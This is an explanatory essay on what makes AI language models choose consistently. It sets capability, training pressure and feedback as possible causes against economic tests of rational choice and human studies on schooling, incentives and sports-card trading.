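# Whether AI models choose consistently because of capability, training pressure or feedback

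## Consistent choice and its three possible causes

Choice consistency is the degree to which a set of choices could all come from one stable ranking of the options. If a person chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water and tea over water, one ranking explains all three choices. If the third choice is water over tea, no ranking does, because tea would have to rank both above and below water. Economists have long tested people for this kind of consistency. More recently, they and computer scientists have tested large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because people now let such programs make decisions about money, hiring and medical care.

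Bigger models tend to do better on these tests. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared 23 models and found that a single ranking fits the choices of the larger and more capable ones more closely. The cause is unclear because models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. After pretraining on large amounts of text, the flagship models went through four further stages. Two of these used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a score shifts it toward the better ones. Alibaba instead trained six smaller models to copy the output of the big ones, a method called distillation, which took about a tenth of the computing time.

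The 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models differ in training recipe as well as size, so a gap in consistency between them could have any of three causes. It could come from greater general skill (capability), from examples that push answers into a pattern (training pressure), or from scoring of the model's own answers (feedback).

### Rankings, utilities and gambles

Two axioms define a consistent ranking. Completeness requires the chooser to judge, for every pair of options, that A is better, that B is better, or that the two are equally good. Transitivity requires that a chooser who takes A over B and B over C also takes A over C. Economists call a breach of transitivity a cycle.

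When choices over a finite list satisfy both axioms, a utility function can describe them by assigning each outcome a number, with preferred outcomes always getting higher numbers. Any choices that a utility function describes also satisfy both axioms, because the order of numbers is never circular. Only the order of the numbers matters, so assigning 3, 2 and 1 to tea, coffee and water is equivalent to assigning 100, 5 and 0. A model has a utility function in this sense if its choices look as if they came from one, even if the function isn't represented anywhere inside the model. Choices that form a cycle have no utility function. They can also expose the chooser to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the chooser with less than at the start.

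Gambles need more structure. Under expected utility, the worth of a gamble L is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

U(L) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + …

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a chooser behaves this way if and only if its choices satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, it finds some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is.

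Expected utility is easy to confuse with expected value, the average amount of money won. Suppose a chooser's utility is the square root of the amount won. A 50% chance of winning 100 has an expected value of 50 and an expected utility of 5, while a sure 40 has a utility of about 6.3. The chooser therefore takes the sure 40, which is 10 less than the gamble's expected value, without breaking any axiom.

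### A test for purchases

Economists often look for a ranking by studying purchases instead of asking about pairs. They give someone a budget, set the prices, see what the person buys, then change the prices and repeat. Each purchase gives information about every other basket the buyer could have afforded.

Suppose a buyer has 10 to spend on two goods. At prices of 1 and 2, the buyer spends all 10 on 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, written (2, 4). At prices of 2 and 1, the buyer spends all 10 on (4, 2). If more is better than less, these choices contradict each other. In the first purchase, (4, 2) would have cost 8, leaving 2 for more of either good, so the buyer must rank (2, 4) above (4, 2). In the second, (2, 4) would have cost 8, and the same reasoning gives the opposite ranking. The baskets can't be equally good either, because each time the buyer could have bought the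 rejected basket and spent the remaining 2 on more.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this reasoning to longer chains. A purchase reveals basket X as preferred to basket Y if the buyer took X when Y was affordable, or if a chain of such purchases leads from X to Y. GARP then requires that X cost at least the full budget when the buyer took Y. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat published a theorem showing that a set of purchases passes GARP if and only if every purchase was the best available according to some utility function that gives more goods a higher number. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that this equivalence is useful because, once a model's purchases pass, no further test of the same data could show that they fail to maximise a utility function.

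GARP is a pass-or-fail test. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how close a set of choices comes to passing, on a scale from 0 to 1. The calculation multiplies every budget by a fraction e and counts a rejected basket as affordable only if it costs no more than the reduced budget. The CCEI is the highest value of e below which no contradictions remain. In the example, each budget is 10 and both rejected baskets cost 8. When e is 0.9, the reduced budget is 9, so both baskets still count as affordable and the contradiction remains. When e is 0.79, the reduced budget is 7.9, so neither basket counts and the contradiction disappears. The threshold is 8/10, so the CCEI is 0.8.

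A CCEI score of 1 normally means that the choices fully satisfy GARP, but Andrews points out an exception. For example, a second buyer with 4 to spend at prices of 1 and 1 takes (2, 2) when (3, 1) would also have cost exactly 4. With 7 to spend at prices of 2 and 1, the same buyer takes (3, 1) when (2, 2) would have cost 6. These choices fail GARP, but the CCEI is still 1 because reducing the budget of 4 by any amount makes (3, 1) unaffordable and removes the contradiction. Andrews proves that this problem has probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range and the chooser spends the whole budget. A high score from a short test also means less than the same score from a long one, because two goods and a handful of budgets give even a careless buyer few chances to be inconsistent.

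### Four properties that studies often merge

Papers in this literature use words like "rationality" and "coherence" for at least four properties. Consistency is how well a chooser's choices fit a single ranking of the options. Decisiveness is how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Agreement with expected-value maximisation means choosing the option with the highest value on average. Resemblance to people means making the choices people make, including their mistakes. A chooser can easily have one of these properties without another.

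A chooser that always picks the first option listed is completely decisive, but its consistency depends entirely on how the options are ordered. If every pair is listed alphabetically, it picks A over B, B over C and A over C, which is a consistent ranking. If the pair A and C is reversed, it picks C over A and its choices form a cycle. If the order is random, a quarter of all triples will be cycles, the same rate as for coin tosses. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, which would make this chooser look indifferent between all the options. The chooser lacks framing invariance, which means giving the same answer when only the wording or order of the options changes. Real models also tend to favour the first option when nothing else separates the options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered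 models a choice between two identical investments, and six of the seven models with publicly released weights favoured the one listed first.

A model can also be consistent without being decisive. If it picks A over B, B over C and A over C six times in ten each, its more frequent choices form one ranking, but it goes against that ranking four times in ten. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found this pattern in DeepSeek, one of five models they tested. They showed each model pairs of short stories in which somebody violates a moral principle such as fairness or loyalty, asked which violation was worse, and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation made 12 sets of questions per model. A set passed a lenient test if the more probable answers formed one ranking of the seven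 principles, and a strict test if those answers also had a probability of at least 90%. DeepSeek passed the lenient test in nine sets and the strict one in none. Across all five models, 36 of 60 sets passed the lenient test and 8 passed the strict one. Even the lenient test is hard to pass by chance, because seven principles make 21 pairs, and coin tosses would produce a complete ranking about once in 400 attempts.

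Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but completeness allows ties, so a chooser that rates every option equally is complete without being decisive. They concede that confident answers might still be arranged at random, so they test separately for cycles. Buchanan and Foster use "decisiveness" differently, to mean the share of probability that a model puts on the listed options rather than on other words. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on other words.

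Buchanan and Foster also supply the clearest case of consistency without expected-value maximisation. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely returns scatter. When a model took one portfolio over another and that one over a third, it went on to make the matching choice between the two ends of the chain in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Yet all 12 were averse to risk. Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's choices with the formula

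V = μ − βR

where μ is the expected return, R is the average of the squared return, and β is the penalty for risk. A β of zero would be expected-value maximisation. Their estimates run from about 0.003 for Qwen3-8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3, a small French model. Consider a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%, against one with a 14% return and a standard deviation of 40%. The formula has Qwen3-8B take the 14% portfolio and Ministral 3 take the 10% one. They disagree, and neither is being inconsistent.

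Even here, the layout of the question affects the models' choices. The figures on chains are corrected for the position of the options. The correction was needed because, when both portfolios were identical, nine of the 12 models put more than 95% of their weight on one of the two labels.

Maximising expected value does not make a model behave like a person. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen3 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Offered a sure sum or a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value overtook the sure sum. Most people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, but the model showed little sign of this. People also tend to show the endowment effect, asking more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, whereas the reasoning models showed the opposite pattern.

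A model can also resemble people without being consistent. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models produced a clean ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people had ranked them in an earlier experiment. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets, so it was a product of the averaging. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Studies commonly pool answers before testing them, and any that do run the same risk.

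### How developers make a model

A language model goes through several stages of training, and each supplies a different signal.

The first is pretraining. A network is trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The signal is the token that actually comes next, and training raises the probability the network gives to it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages, notes that a base model may well follow a quiz question with another one, since quiz questions tend to come in lists. This makes it hard to test how base models choose, because a strange answer may come from a strange ranking of the options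 or from failing to recognize that a choice was requested.

Instruction tuning trains a model on instructions paired with good responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests on base models, explains that only the tokens of the response count toward the training signal. This teaches the model to imitate the response. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, notes that the model learns nothing about how that response compares with others.

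In preference tuning, people, or a model standing in for them, choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgments, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Because a reward model gives each answer a single score, it cannot rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, so preference tuning may well push a model toward one consistent ranking of answers. It is unclear whether this also affects the model's choices between outcomes in the world, and Mazeika and colleagues warn against equating a reward model with the language model's own values.

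In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody shows the model how to reach the answer. In the common version, used in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model learns from differences between attempts, so it learns very little when nearly all of them give the same answer. Developers rely heavily on this stage to make reasoning models, which, unlike conversational models, write out long working before they answer.

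Some developers don't follow this order. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of base models with their finished versions, includes Apertus 1.5, whose developers put reinforcement learning before direct preference optimization. It also includes a version of Olmo 3 that went from base model to reinforcement learning without separate instruction tuning.

### Capability, training pressure and feedback

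Capability means general skill at understanding options and working out their consequences. Developers raise it mainly by scaling up pretraining. It could produce consistent choices by reducing calculation errors. For example, a model that cannot work out that a 30% chance of 200 is worth 60 on average may rate the gamble above a sure 50 in one question and below a sure 40 in the next.

Training pressure is the push from training examples or objectives toward a certain pattern of answers. It can work without any gain in skill. Liu and colleagues illustrate its strength. They trained three base models on survey answers from two groups who disagreed, varying each group's share in steps of ten percentage points. On questions covered in training, the models sided with the majority group more often than the training examples did, so their answers were more uniform than the somewhat contradictory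 examples they learned from.

Feedback is an evaluation of the chooser's own choices, such as a trading loss or a reward in reinforcement learning. A model receives feedback when its own answer is scored, whereas it is under training pressure when it learns to imitate a written answer.

Capability, pressure and feedback can each arise in more than one stage of training, so a researcher cannot identify the cause of consistent choice by testing a model before and after each stage. That would work if pretraining supplied only capability, instruction and preference tuning only pressure, and reinforcement learning only feedback.

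Pretraining also exerts pressure. People with opinions wrote most of the text, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data explains why large models from different companies rank outcomes similarly. Some of the text is also effectively instruction data. Alibaba used its earlier Qwen2.5 models to write textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and instructions for Qwen3's pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instruction data and written-out reasoning into a late part of Olmo 3's base training. Such base models have already been trained on many examples of how an assistant answers.

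Reinforcement learning raises capability. Qwen3's largest model went from 70.1 to 85.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems over 170 steps of reinforcement learning. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect more cleanly in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch, saved copies along the way, and applied reinforcement learning directly to the copies, rewarding only correct final answers. On a copy that had read 4 billion tokens, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from about 2% to about 18%, though some early runs failed to improve at all. If a model like this also began to choose more consistently, the reward and the added skill would be equally plausible causes.

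The order of the training stages also matters. Reinforcement learning straight after pretraining raised both the model's accuracy on a single attempt and its chance of getting at least one of 32 attempts right. When reinforcement learning followed supervised training on worked solutions, which uses the same method as instruction tuning, single-attempt accuracy rose but the chance of success in 32 attempts fell. In that case, the model seems to have become more decisive rather than able to solve a wider range of problems. The supervised training also lowered scores on six general tests by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, so a stage that mainly exerts training pressure can also reduce capability.

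Preference tuning is hard to assign to one of the three causes. It is feedback when people judge answers that the model itself wrote, but closer to training pressure when the answer pairs come from another model. Distillation is even harder to classify, because a student model that copies its teacher's output can pick up the teacher's skill and its ranking of options in the same step. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raise distillation as a possible reason why a smaller model in their tests chose more coherently than a larger model from the same family.

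Feedback in training also doesn't usually target inconsistent choices directly. A trader who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A loses money by going round that cycle, but none of the stages above, as developers usually run them, penalizes a model for making the same choices. A program that checks mathematics, for example, rewards a correct answer regardless of what the model would say about tea and coffee. If reinforcement learning makes choices more consistent, it probably does so indirectly, by adding skill or by building habits of working things through that carry over to other questions.

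## Ability and schooling as causes of consistent choice in people

People vary widely in reasoning skill and education, so if capability makes a chooser more consistent, the effect should be visible in people. More able and better-educated people do tend to come closer to following a single ranking of their options, but two studies of whether schooling is the cause reached opposite results.

### Who chooses consistently

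Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a purchase test to 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts, knowing that a fair coin would decide which account paid out. A computer drew the budget line for each decision at random. One line might offer 100 points in the first account, 50 in the second, or any mix in between. On that line, a very cautious person would take about 33 points in each account, while a person who cared only about the average payout would put everything into the first, and both would be choosing consistently. The computer then picked one of the 25 decisions at random, and the person received 25 euro cents for each point earned on it.

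The Dutch participants had an average CCEI of 0.881. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version, even though that test was twice as long. Among the Dutch participants, the most educated scored 0.026 higher than the least educated, after allowing for age, sex, income, occupation and household. The top income group scored 0.033 above the bottom one, men scored 0.024 above women, and people over 65 scored 0.051 below people under 35. These gaps are small compared with the differences between individuals, and all the characteristics together accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores.

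A person can have a perfect CCEI and still choose badly. Someone who puts everything into the first account every time never contradicts themselves, but on many lines that account is the more expensive one, and since the coin is fair, they get nothing for the extra cost. Choi and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, in which they added a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts and prices swapped, and recalculated the CCEI. The average fell to 0.733. The education gap more than doubled, to 0.060, while the gaps by income and sex shrank and became statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is some reason to think that education tracks skill here and isn't just a stand-in for money.

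Consistency was also associated with wealth. Among 517 households, those whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher on the CCEI had about 18% more wealth, with income, education and occupation held fixed. The estimate changed little when Choi and colleagues added earlier income, tolerance for risk or conscientiousness. They read this as evidence of a general decision-making ability that affects people's lives as well as their laboratory scores. Wealth could also make people more consistent, because people with more money get more practice at managing it.

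A short reasoning test captures little of this ability. As part of the panel, 467 of the participants had answered three questions with tempting wrong answers. One asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. The correlation between this test and the CCEI was 0.19. Three questions measure reasoning only crudely, so the true correlation is probably stronger, but it would have to be much stronger before anyone could treat consistency and reasoning skill as the same thing.

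### Children and undergraduates

Another way to look for an effect of ability is to compare age groups. In *GARP for Kids* (2001), Harbaugh, Krause and Berry tested 31 second graders (about 7 years old), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 economics undergraduates (about 21) in Oregon. Each participant got 11 pages, each listing three to seven combinations of bags of potato chips and boxes of juice, and circled the best combination on every page. Every combination listed was within the budget, so participants did not have to do any arithmetic. They then went through the pages again and could change their answers. At the end, each participant took home the snacks they had chosen on one page.

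The table compares the results with simulated random choices. A choice counts as a violation if it contradicts any of the other ten. The last column is a version of the CCEI.

| Group | Average violations | Share with none | Efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Random choices | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

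Even the 7-year-olds chose far more consistently than they would have by chance. Violations halved between ages 7 and 11 and then hardly changed, although the undergraduates had ten more years of development and were a more select group. Harbaugh and colleagues caution that a harder test might have shown further improvement.

They also had mathematics scores for 37 of the sixth graders. Children with higher scores made slightly fewer violations, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. The estimate is compatible with a range from about 1.4 fewer violations per standard deviation of mathematics score to about 0.6 more. *The role of intelligence in decision‐making in early adolescence* (Flouri, Moulton and Ploubidis, 2018) studied 12,514 British children and found that more intelligent 11-year-olds made better decisions, even after adjusting for background. But its gambling task scored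 how often a child bet on the more likely outcome, which is closer to expected-value maximisation than to consistency.

For a comparison group in *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh and colleagues first tested economics graduate students and faculty, who knew the theory behind the test. The comparison failed because most of them picked extreme combinations, such as all chips or all juice, and explained afterwards that they knew this would guarantee a pass. They cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they wanted. People can therefore choose consistently by following a rule, without getting better at weighing the options. A language model trained on the economics literature could in principle do the same.

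### Changing how much schooling people get

None of these comparisons can separate the effect of schooling from the effect of whatever leads people to get more of it. Older children have also had more practice at spending money. A better design is to change some people's schooling and compare them with similar people whose schooling stays the same.

Hyuncheol Bryant Kim, Syngjoo Choi (who also worked on the Dutch study), Booyuel Kim and Cristian Pop-Eleches ran a randomised trial of financial support for schooling in Malawi and published the results in 2018. According to *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, the researchers randomly chose classrooms in 33 public secondary schools in 2012 and gave the girls in them a year's tuition and fees, plus a cash stipend. The support was worth about $70 per girl and depended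 on her staying in school. Four years later, the researchers tested girls who had been in 9th or 10th grade. They left out the 11th graders because those students had graduated and were harder to track, according to the trial's AEA RCT Registry entry.

In the follow-up, the girls divided money between risky options in one set of choices and between earlier and later payment dates in the other. Girls who had received the support in 9th grade scored 3.3 percentage points higher for consistency in the first set and 3.1 points higher in the second. These gains are about as large as the consistency gap between the top and bottom income groups in the Netherlands. Girls who had received the support in 10th grade showed no gain.

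The girls who became more consistent were the 9th graders, whose education also changed the most. This fits the idea that education made them more consistent. Malawian primary school is free and secondary school is not, so 9th grade is when many families first face fees. The support cut the dropout rate of 9th graders by 8.3 percentage points. *Can Financial Education Support Increase Economic Rationality?*, an earlier conference summary of the trial, reports that the support raised the share passing a national exam by 12.9 points among 9th graders and 4.6 points among 10th graders.

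It is less clear how the extra education helped. Differences in cognitive ability, personality and economic preferences together explained only about a third of the gain, according to J-PAL. The girls also received cash, and managing a stipend for a year may have taught them something about money. The result appeared in one grade but not the other, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

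In 1972, the government in England raised the minimum school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for anyone born after 1 September 1957. A child born even a day too early could still leave at 15, as *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* (2025) explains, while almost everyone covered by the new rule stayed the extra year. Birth dates near the cutoff are close to random, so comparing people born just before and just after it is much like comparing people assigned the extra year by lottery.

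Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce (2019), in *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*, surveyed 2,700 people born in a 36-month window on either side of that date. Each made 25 risky choices for real money. The reform had raised education, qualifications and incomes, but Banks and colleagues found no effect on the quality of decisions. This result is also relevant to the Dutch income gap, because if higher income by itself made people consistent, the reform should have done so too, unless the rise in income was too small to matter.

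Several differences between the two studies could explain why they disagree. The Malawian girls took the test four years after the support began, whereas the English participants took it decades after leaving school, by which time any gain could have faded or people with less schooling could have caught up. The extra schooling also came at different stages, because the support in Malawi kept some girls from dropping out near the start of secondary school, while the English pupils already had schooling up to 15.

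A third possibility is that the English effect was real but too small to detect. The reform changed schooling only for people who would otherwise have left at 15. If they made up a third of the sample, a gain of 0.03 in their consistency scores would raise the sample's average by only 0.01, which is hard to detect with 2,700 people. The English result is good evidence against a large, lasting effect of one more year at school, but much weaker evidence about the effect of several more years or of skill that people acquire outside school.

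### Skill, effort and the demands of the task

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, argue that performance depends jointly on a person's cognitive capital, their effort and the demands of the task, so skill does not raise performance by a fixed amount. Cognitive capital is their term for the methods, rules of thumb and experience that a person brings to a task. Effort can be increased by pay. They offer this as a loose framework and don't write down an equation.

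The framework came out of an informal review of 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for doing well. The most common result was that higher pay made no difference to average performance, although economists had often assumed that enough money would eliminate irrational behaviour. Higher pay did often reduce the variation in people's answers. Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated study in which raising the stakes alone made people follow a principle of rational choice, such as transitivity, that they had violated at low stakes.

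Their explanation is that paying people makes them try harder, which helps only those who have a good method to apply. In one of the experiments, accounting researchers paid people $2.42 for each judgment problem they got right. Overall, the share making errors fell only from 46% to 41%. Among people who scored high on a test of perceptual skill, it fell from 44% to 21%, and the others did not improve. In another experiment, people bid for a company in a problem so difficult that hardly anyone finds the best bid, and they bid no better when playing for real money.

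Skill is necessary for incentives to work, but it isn't always enough. If a task is easy, people do well without being paid, so extra effort can improve little. Effort can even make performance worse. In a third experiment, people predicted which students had won honours, using a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Paid participants tried harder but tended to abandon it, and got 63% right.

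Differences in how demanding the tasks are also help explain why studies of ability and consistency give such uneven results. The snack test needed so little skill that 11-year-olds did as well as undergraduates. Changing how a test is displayed can also make it easier. *Holt-Laury as a gumball machine* (2025) redraws a standard test in which people choose between a safer and a riskier gamble as the odds of the better prize rise. A consistent person switches to the riskier gamble only once. Nearly 80% of adolescents who saw the gumball machines were consistent, far more than in a separate sample who saw the usual list, though older and abler teenagers still did better. A researcher who used only the list would have mistaken some of the difficulty of reading it for unstable preferences.

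Camerer and Hogarth also doubt that skill carries over well from one task to another. In one auction experiment, bidders in groups of three gradually learned to bid less, because the winner tends to be whoever has overestimated the prize the most. When the groups grew to six, this risk increased, but the bidders raised their bids when they should have lowered them further. If school skills are this specialised, an extra year of lessons could raise people's qualifications without changing their choices between gambles, as happened in England. The Dutch link with wealth and the gains in Malawi suggest instead that the skills are more general.

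Participants in the Dutch and Oregon experiments had to rely on skill without feedback. The Dutch participants did not find out which account had paid in any round while they were still choosing, and the children received one bag of snacks after their last decision. The payment rule also did not penalise inconsistency itself. A person whose choices on two lines contradicted each other still received the payout from whichever decision the computer drew. Pupils get plenty of feedback at school, but it is mostly about whether their answers are right and seldom about whether their own choices are consistent. Camerer and Hogarth thought that incentives would have little effect unless people also learned how good their earlier decisions had been. Traders do learn this, because a bad trade costs them money.

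## Sports-card traders and the endowment effect

If losses from bad trades teach people to choose consistently, experienced traders should be more consistent than novices. In a 2003 study, the economist John List tested this using the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to ask more to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it. Sports-card dealers showed little sign of the effect, while ordinary collectors showed it strongly. Later experiments suggest that trading causes part of this difference. It is less clear that trading makes people better at ranking things, since it may only make them more comfortable with swapping them.

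### The card-show experiment

*Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, a review of research on markets, describes an experiment in which List recruited 74 dealers and 74 ordinary visitors at a sports-card show. Each person received one of two souvenirs at random: a ticket stub from a famous baseball game or a certificate marking a famous player's achievement. They held it while they filled out a five-minute survey, and then List offered to swap it for the other one. He had checked beforehand that people valued the two about equally. In exit interviews, 95% said they would keep their souvenir, which means few people were choosing the one they expected to resell for more.

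People with a stable ranking should swap half the time on average. For example, if 70% of them prefer the ticket stub, then 70% of those who start with the certificate should swap, and 30% of those who start with the stub. The two rates add up to 100% whatever share prefers the stub, so they always average 50%.

Across the whole sample, the two rates averaged only 34%. Dealers averaged about 45%, close enough to 50% that the gap could be due to chance, while ordinary visitors averaged about 23%. Like the dealers, visitors who made six or more trades a month showed no significant endowment effect.

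A visitor who would keep whichever item they were given, the stub or the certificate, has no single ranking of the two. But each visitor was given only one item, so the experiment can reveal this inconsistency in a group but not in an individual. For the same reason, a swap rate of 50% doesn't prove that anyone is consistent. People who decided by tossing a coin would also swap half the time.

### Selection or learning

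Dealers might show a weaker endowment effect than collectors even if trading taught them nothing. People who find it easy to part with things probably enjoy dealing more, and dealers who overvalue their own stock will struggle to sell it and may give up. Either way, the people still trading after several years would be the ones who never had much of an endowment effect.

List's first answer was to return to the same market about a year later and retest some of the same people. Comparing people with their earlier selves removes the effect of any fixed difference between keen traders and everyone else, and he concluded that experience played a significant part. But the participants had decided how much to trade in the meantime, and whatever made them trade more could also have changed how they chose.

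His second answer was to give some people a reason to trade. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, recruited 60 people at a card show near Chicago in September 2007 who made no trades in a typical month and signed a promise to return. After a swap test like the earlier one, half of them received about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, chosen to interest the dealers at the show, and a ticket in a $500 lottery for every trade they made. The hour people arrived determined who got the gift and tickets. List tested both groups again in December and February, using different goods each time.

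| Share who swapped | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given cards and rewarded for trading | 10% | 34% | 55% |
| Not given either | 13% | 11% | 21% |

Only two people dropped out completely, and the result holds even if everyone who missed a session would have behaved in the way least favourable to it. This result is much better evidence for learning than the comparison of dealers and visitors.

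List himself noted that the sample was small, although chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one in February. The more serious problem he raised is that people who had spent months earning lottery tickets for trades may have thought he wanted them to swap. The tickets also rewarded every trade, good or bad, so this feedback encouraged trading in general rather than trades that suited people.

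In a separate experiment, Ali Hortaçsu, List and colleagues gave inexperienced people incentives to trade on eBay for two months. According to the science news site PsyPost, the participants' endowment effect shrank, and their brain activity came to look like that of experienced traders. The researchers took this to mean that trading makes selling less painful. List had earlier found that experienced people asked about $17 less than novices when selling but offered only $2 to $4 more when buying. This also suggests that experience mainly changes how people feel about giving things up.

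### Discovering tastes and losing a fear of trading

One explanation for these results is that traders learn what they like. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have stable preferences but find out what they are only through practice and feedback. On this view, inconsistent choices are mostly early mistakes. List similarly suggested that the experienced traders he studied swap more because they are surer of what the goods are worth to them.

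*Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) cites some evidence that feedback matters here. In an earlier experiment on the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that violates the independence axiom, practice reduced violations only when people also received feedback.

Delaney and colleagues also simulated the discovery of tastes in an online experiment with 646 people. Participants spent a budget on bread, which was always worth 65 points a unit, and on invented fruits with true values between 50 and 80. They saw only a rough guess of each fruit's value until they bought a unit, when the software replaced the guess with the true value. Participants reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds, as Plott's hypothesis predicts.

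However, the buyers did not discover all of their preferences. Suppose a fruit is worth 75 points, but a buyer first guesses 55. A buyer who always takes the bread instead is perfectly consistent, but loses 10 points a unit and never learns what the fruit is worth. Buyers correct their overestimates when they try a fruit and are disappointed, but they have no reason to try a fruit they underestimate. Stable choices are therefore poor evidence that people have found their real preferences.

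Delaney and colleagues assigned the tastes and the software did the learning, so the experiment shows what would happen if people learned their tastes by consuming things, not that they do. It also separates the experience of consuming a good from that of trading it, since eating an unfamiliar vegetable teaches a person whether they like it in a way that trading a card does not. It is still unclear whether tasting real goods beforehand weakens the endowment effect.

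That distinction is a problem for List's explanation. In a 2004 experiment, he offered people from the card market a choice between mugs and chocolate bars, and those who made 11 or more card trades a month again showed less of an endowment effect. Engelmann and Hollard point out in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"* (2009) that trading cards should hardly help anyone learn whether they prefer a mug to a chocolate bar.

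Choice uncertainty is doubt about which good one prefers, while trade uncertainty is doubt about the exchange itself. A person with trade uncertainty may overestimate the risk of a bad deal, or worry about offending the experimenter by handing back what looked like a gift. Exchange experiments use goods of similar value, so even a small worry can stop a swap. Unlike knowledge of cards, ease with trading carries over to other goods.

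Engelmann and Hollard tested this idea with 74 participants, mostly economics students, in Martinique. The three trading rounds paired coffee with rice, crisps with cola, and a notepad with a pen. In half the sessions, trading was optional. In the others, anyone who still had their original type of good at the end of a round had to give it back, so people had to trade to take anything home. Afterwards, each person received either a rewritable DVD or a pack of copy paper and could privately swap it for the other.

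The free traders swapped 32% of the time, a clear endowment effect. The forced traders swapped 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. Both groups had handled the same goods for the same time, so they had similar chances to learn what they liked. The difference was that some of the forced traders had made trades they would normally have avoided.

This may explain why List's traders needed so much experience. People who are nervous about trading avoid the trades that would show them it is safe, so Engelmann and Hollard call a free market "a rather poor teacher". Among their free traders, the ten people who had made two or three trades swapped no more often in the final test than the ten who had made none. Those groups are too small to be conclusive, and the overall difference between free and forced trading was borderline significant (p = 0.054 in their regression).

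Forced trading might also have taught participants that the experimenters wanted them to swap. Engelmann and Hollard reply that this too would be a concern about the exchange, not the goods. The reply is fair, but it doesn't rule out that people picked up a habit of swapping that would disappear outside the laboratory.

If trade uncertainty is the main cause, List's swap tests are weaker evidence about choice consistency than they seem. A collector who keeps the certificate may consistently prefer the ticket stub slightly, but not by enough to make up for an awkward exchange with a stranger. Without that awkwardness, more collectors would swap even though their rankings hadn't changed.

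### Consistency without swapping

List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, avoided this problem by using a test in which nobody had to give anything up. They gave 6- to 18-year-olds the same kind of GARP test with snacks that Harbaugh and colleagues had used in Oregon. Some had come to a shopping mall for a sports-card show, and others were just visiting the mall. The card traders averaged fewer than two violations, and the others averaged about 4.5.

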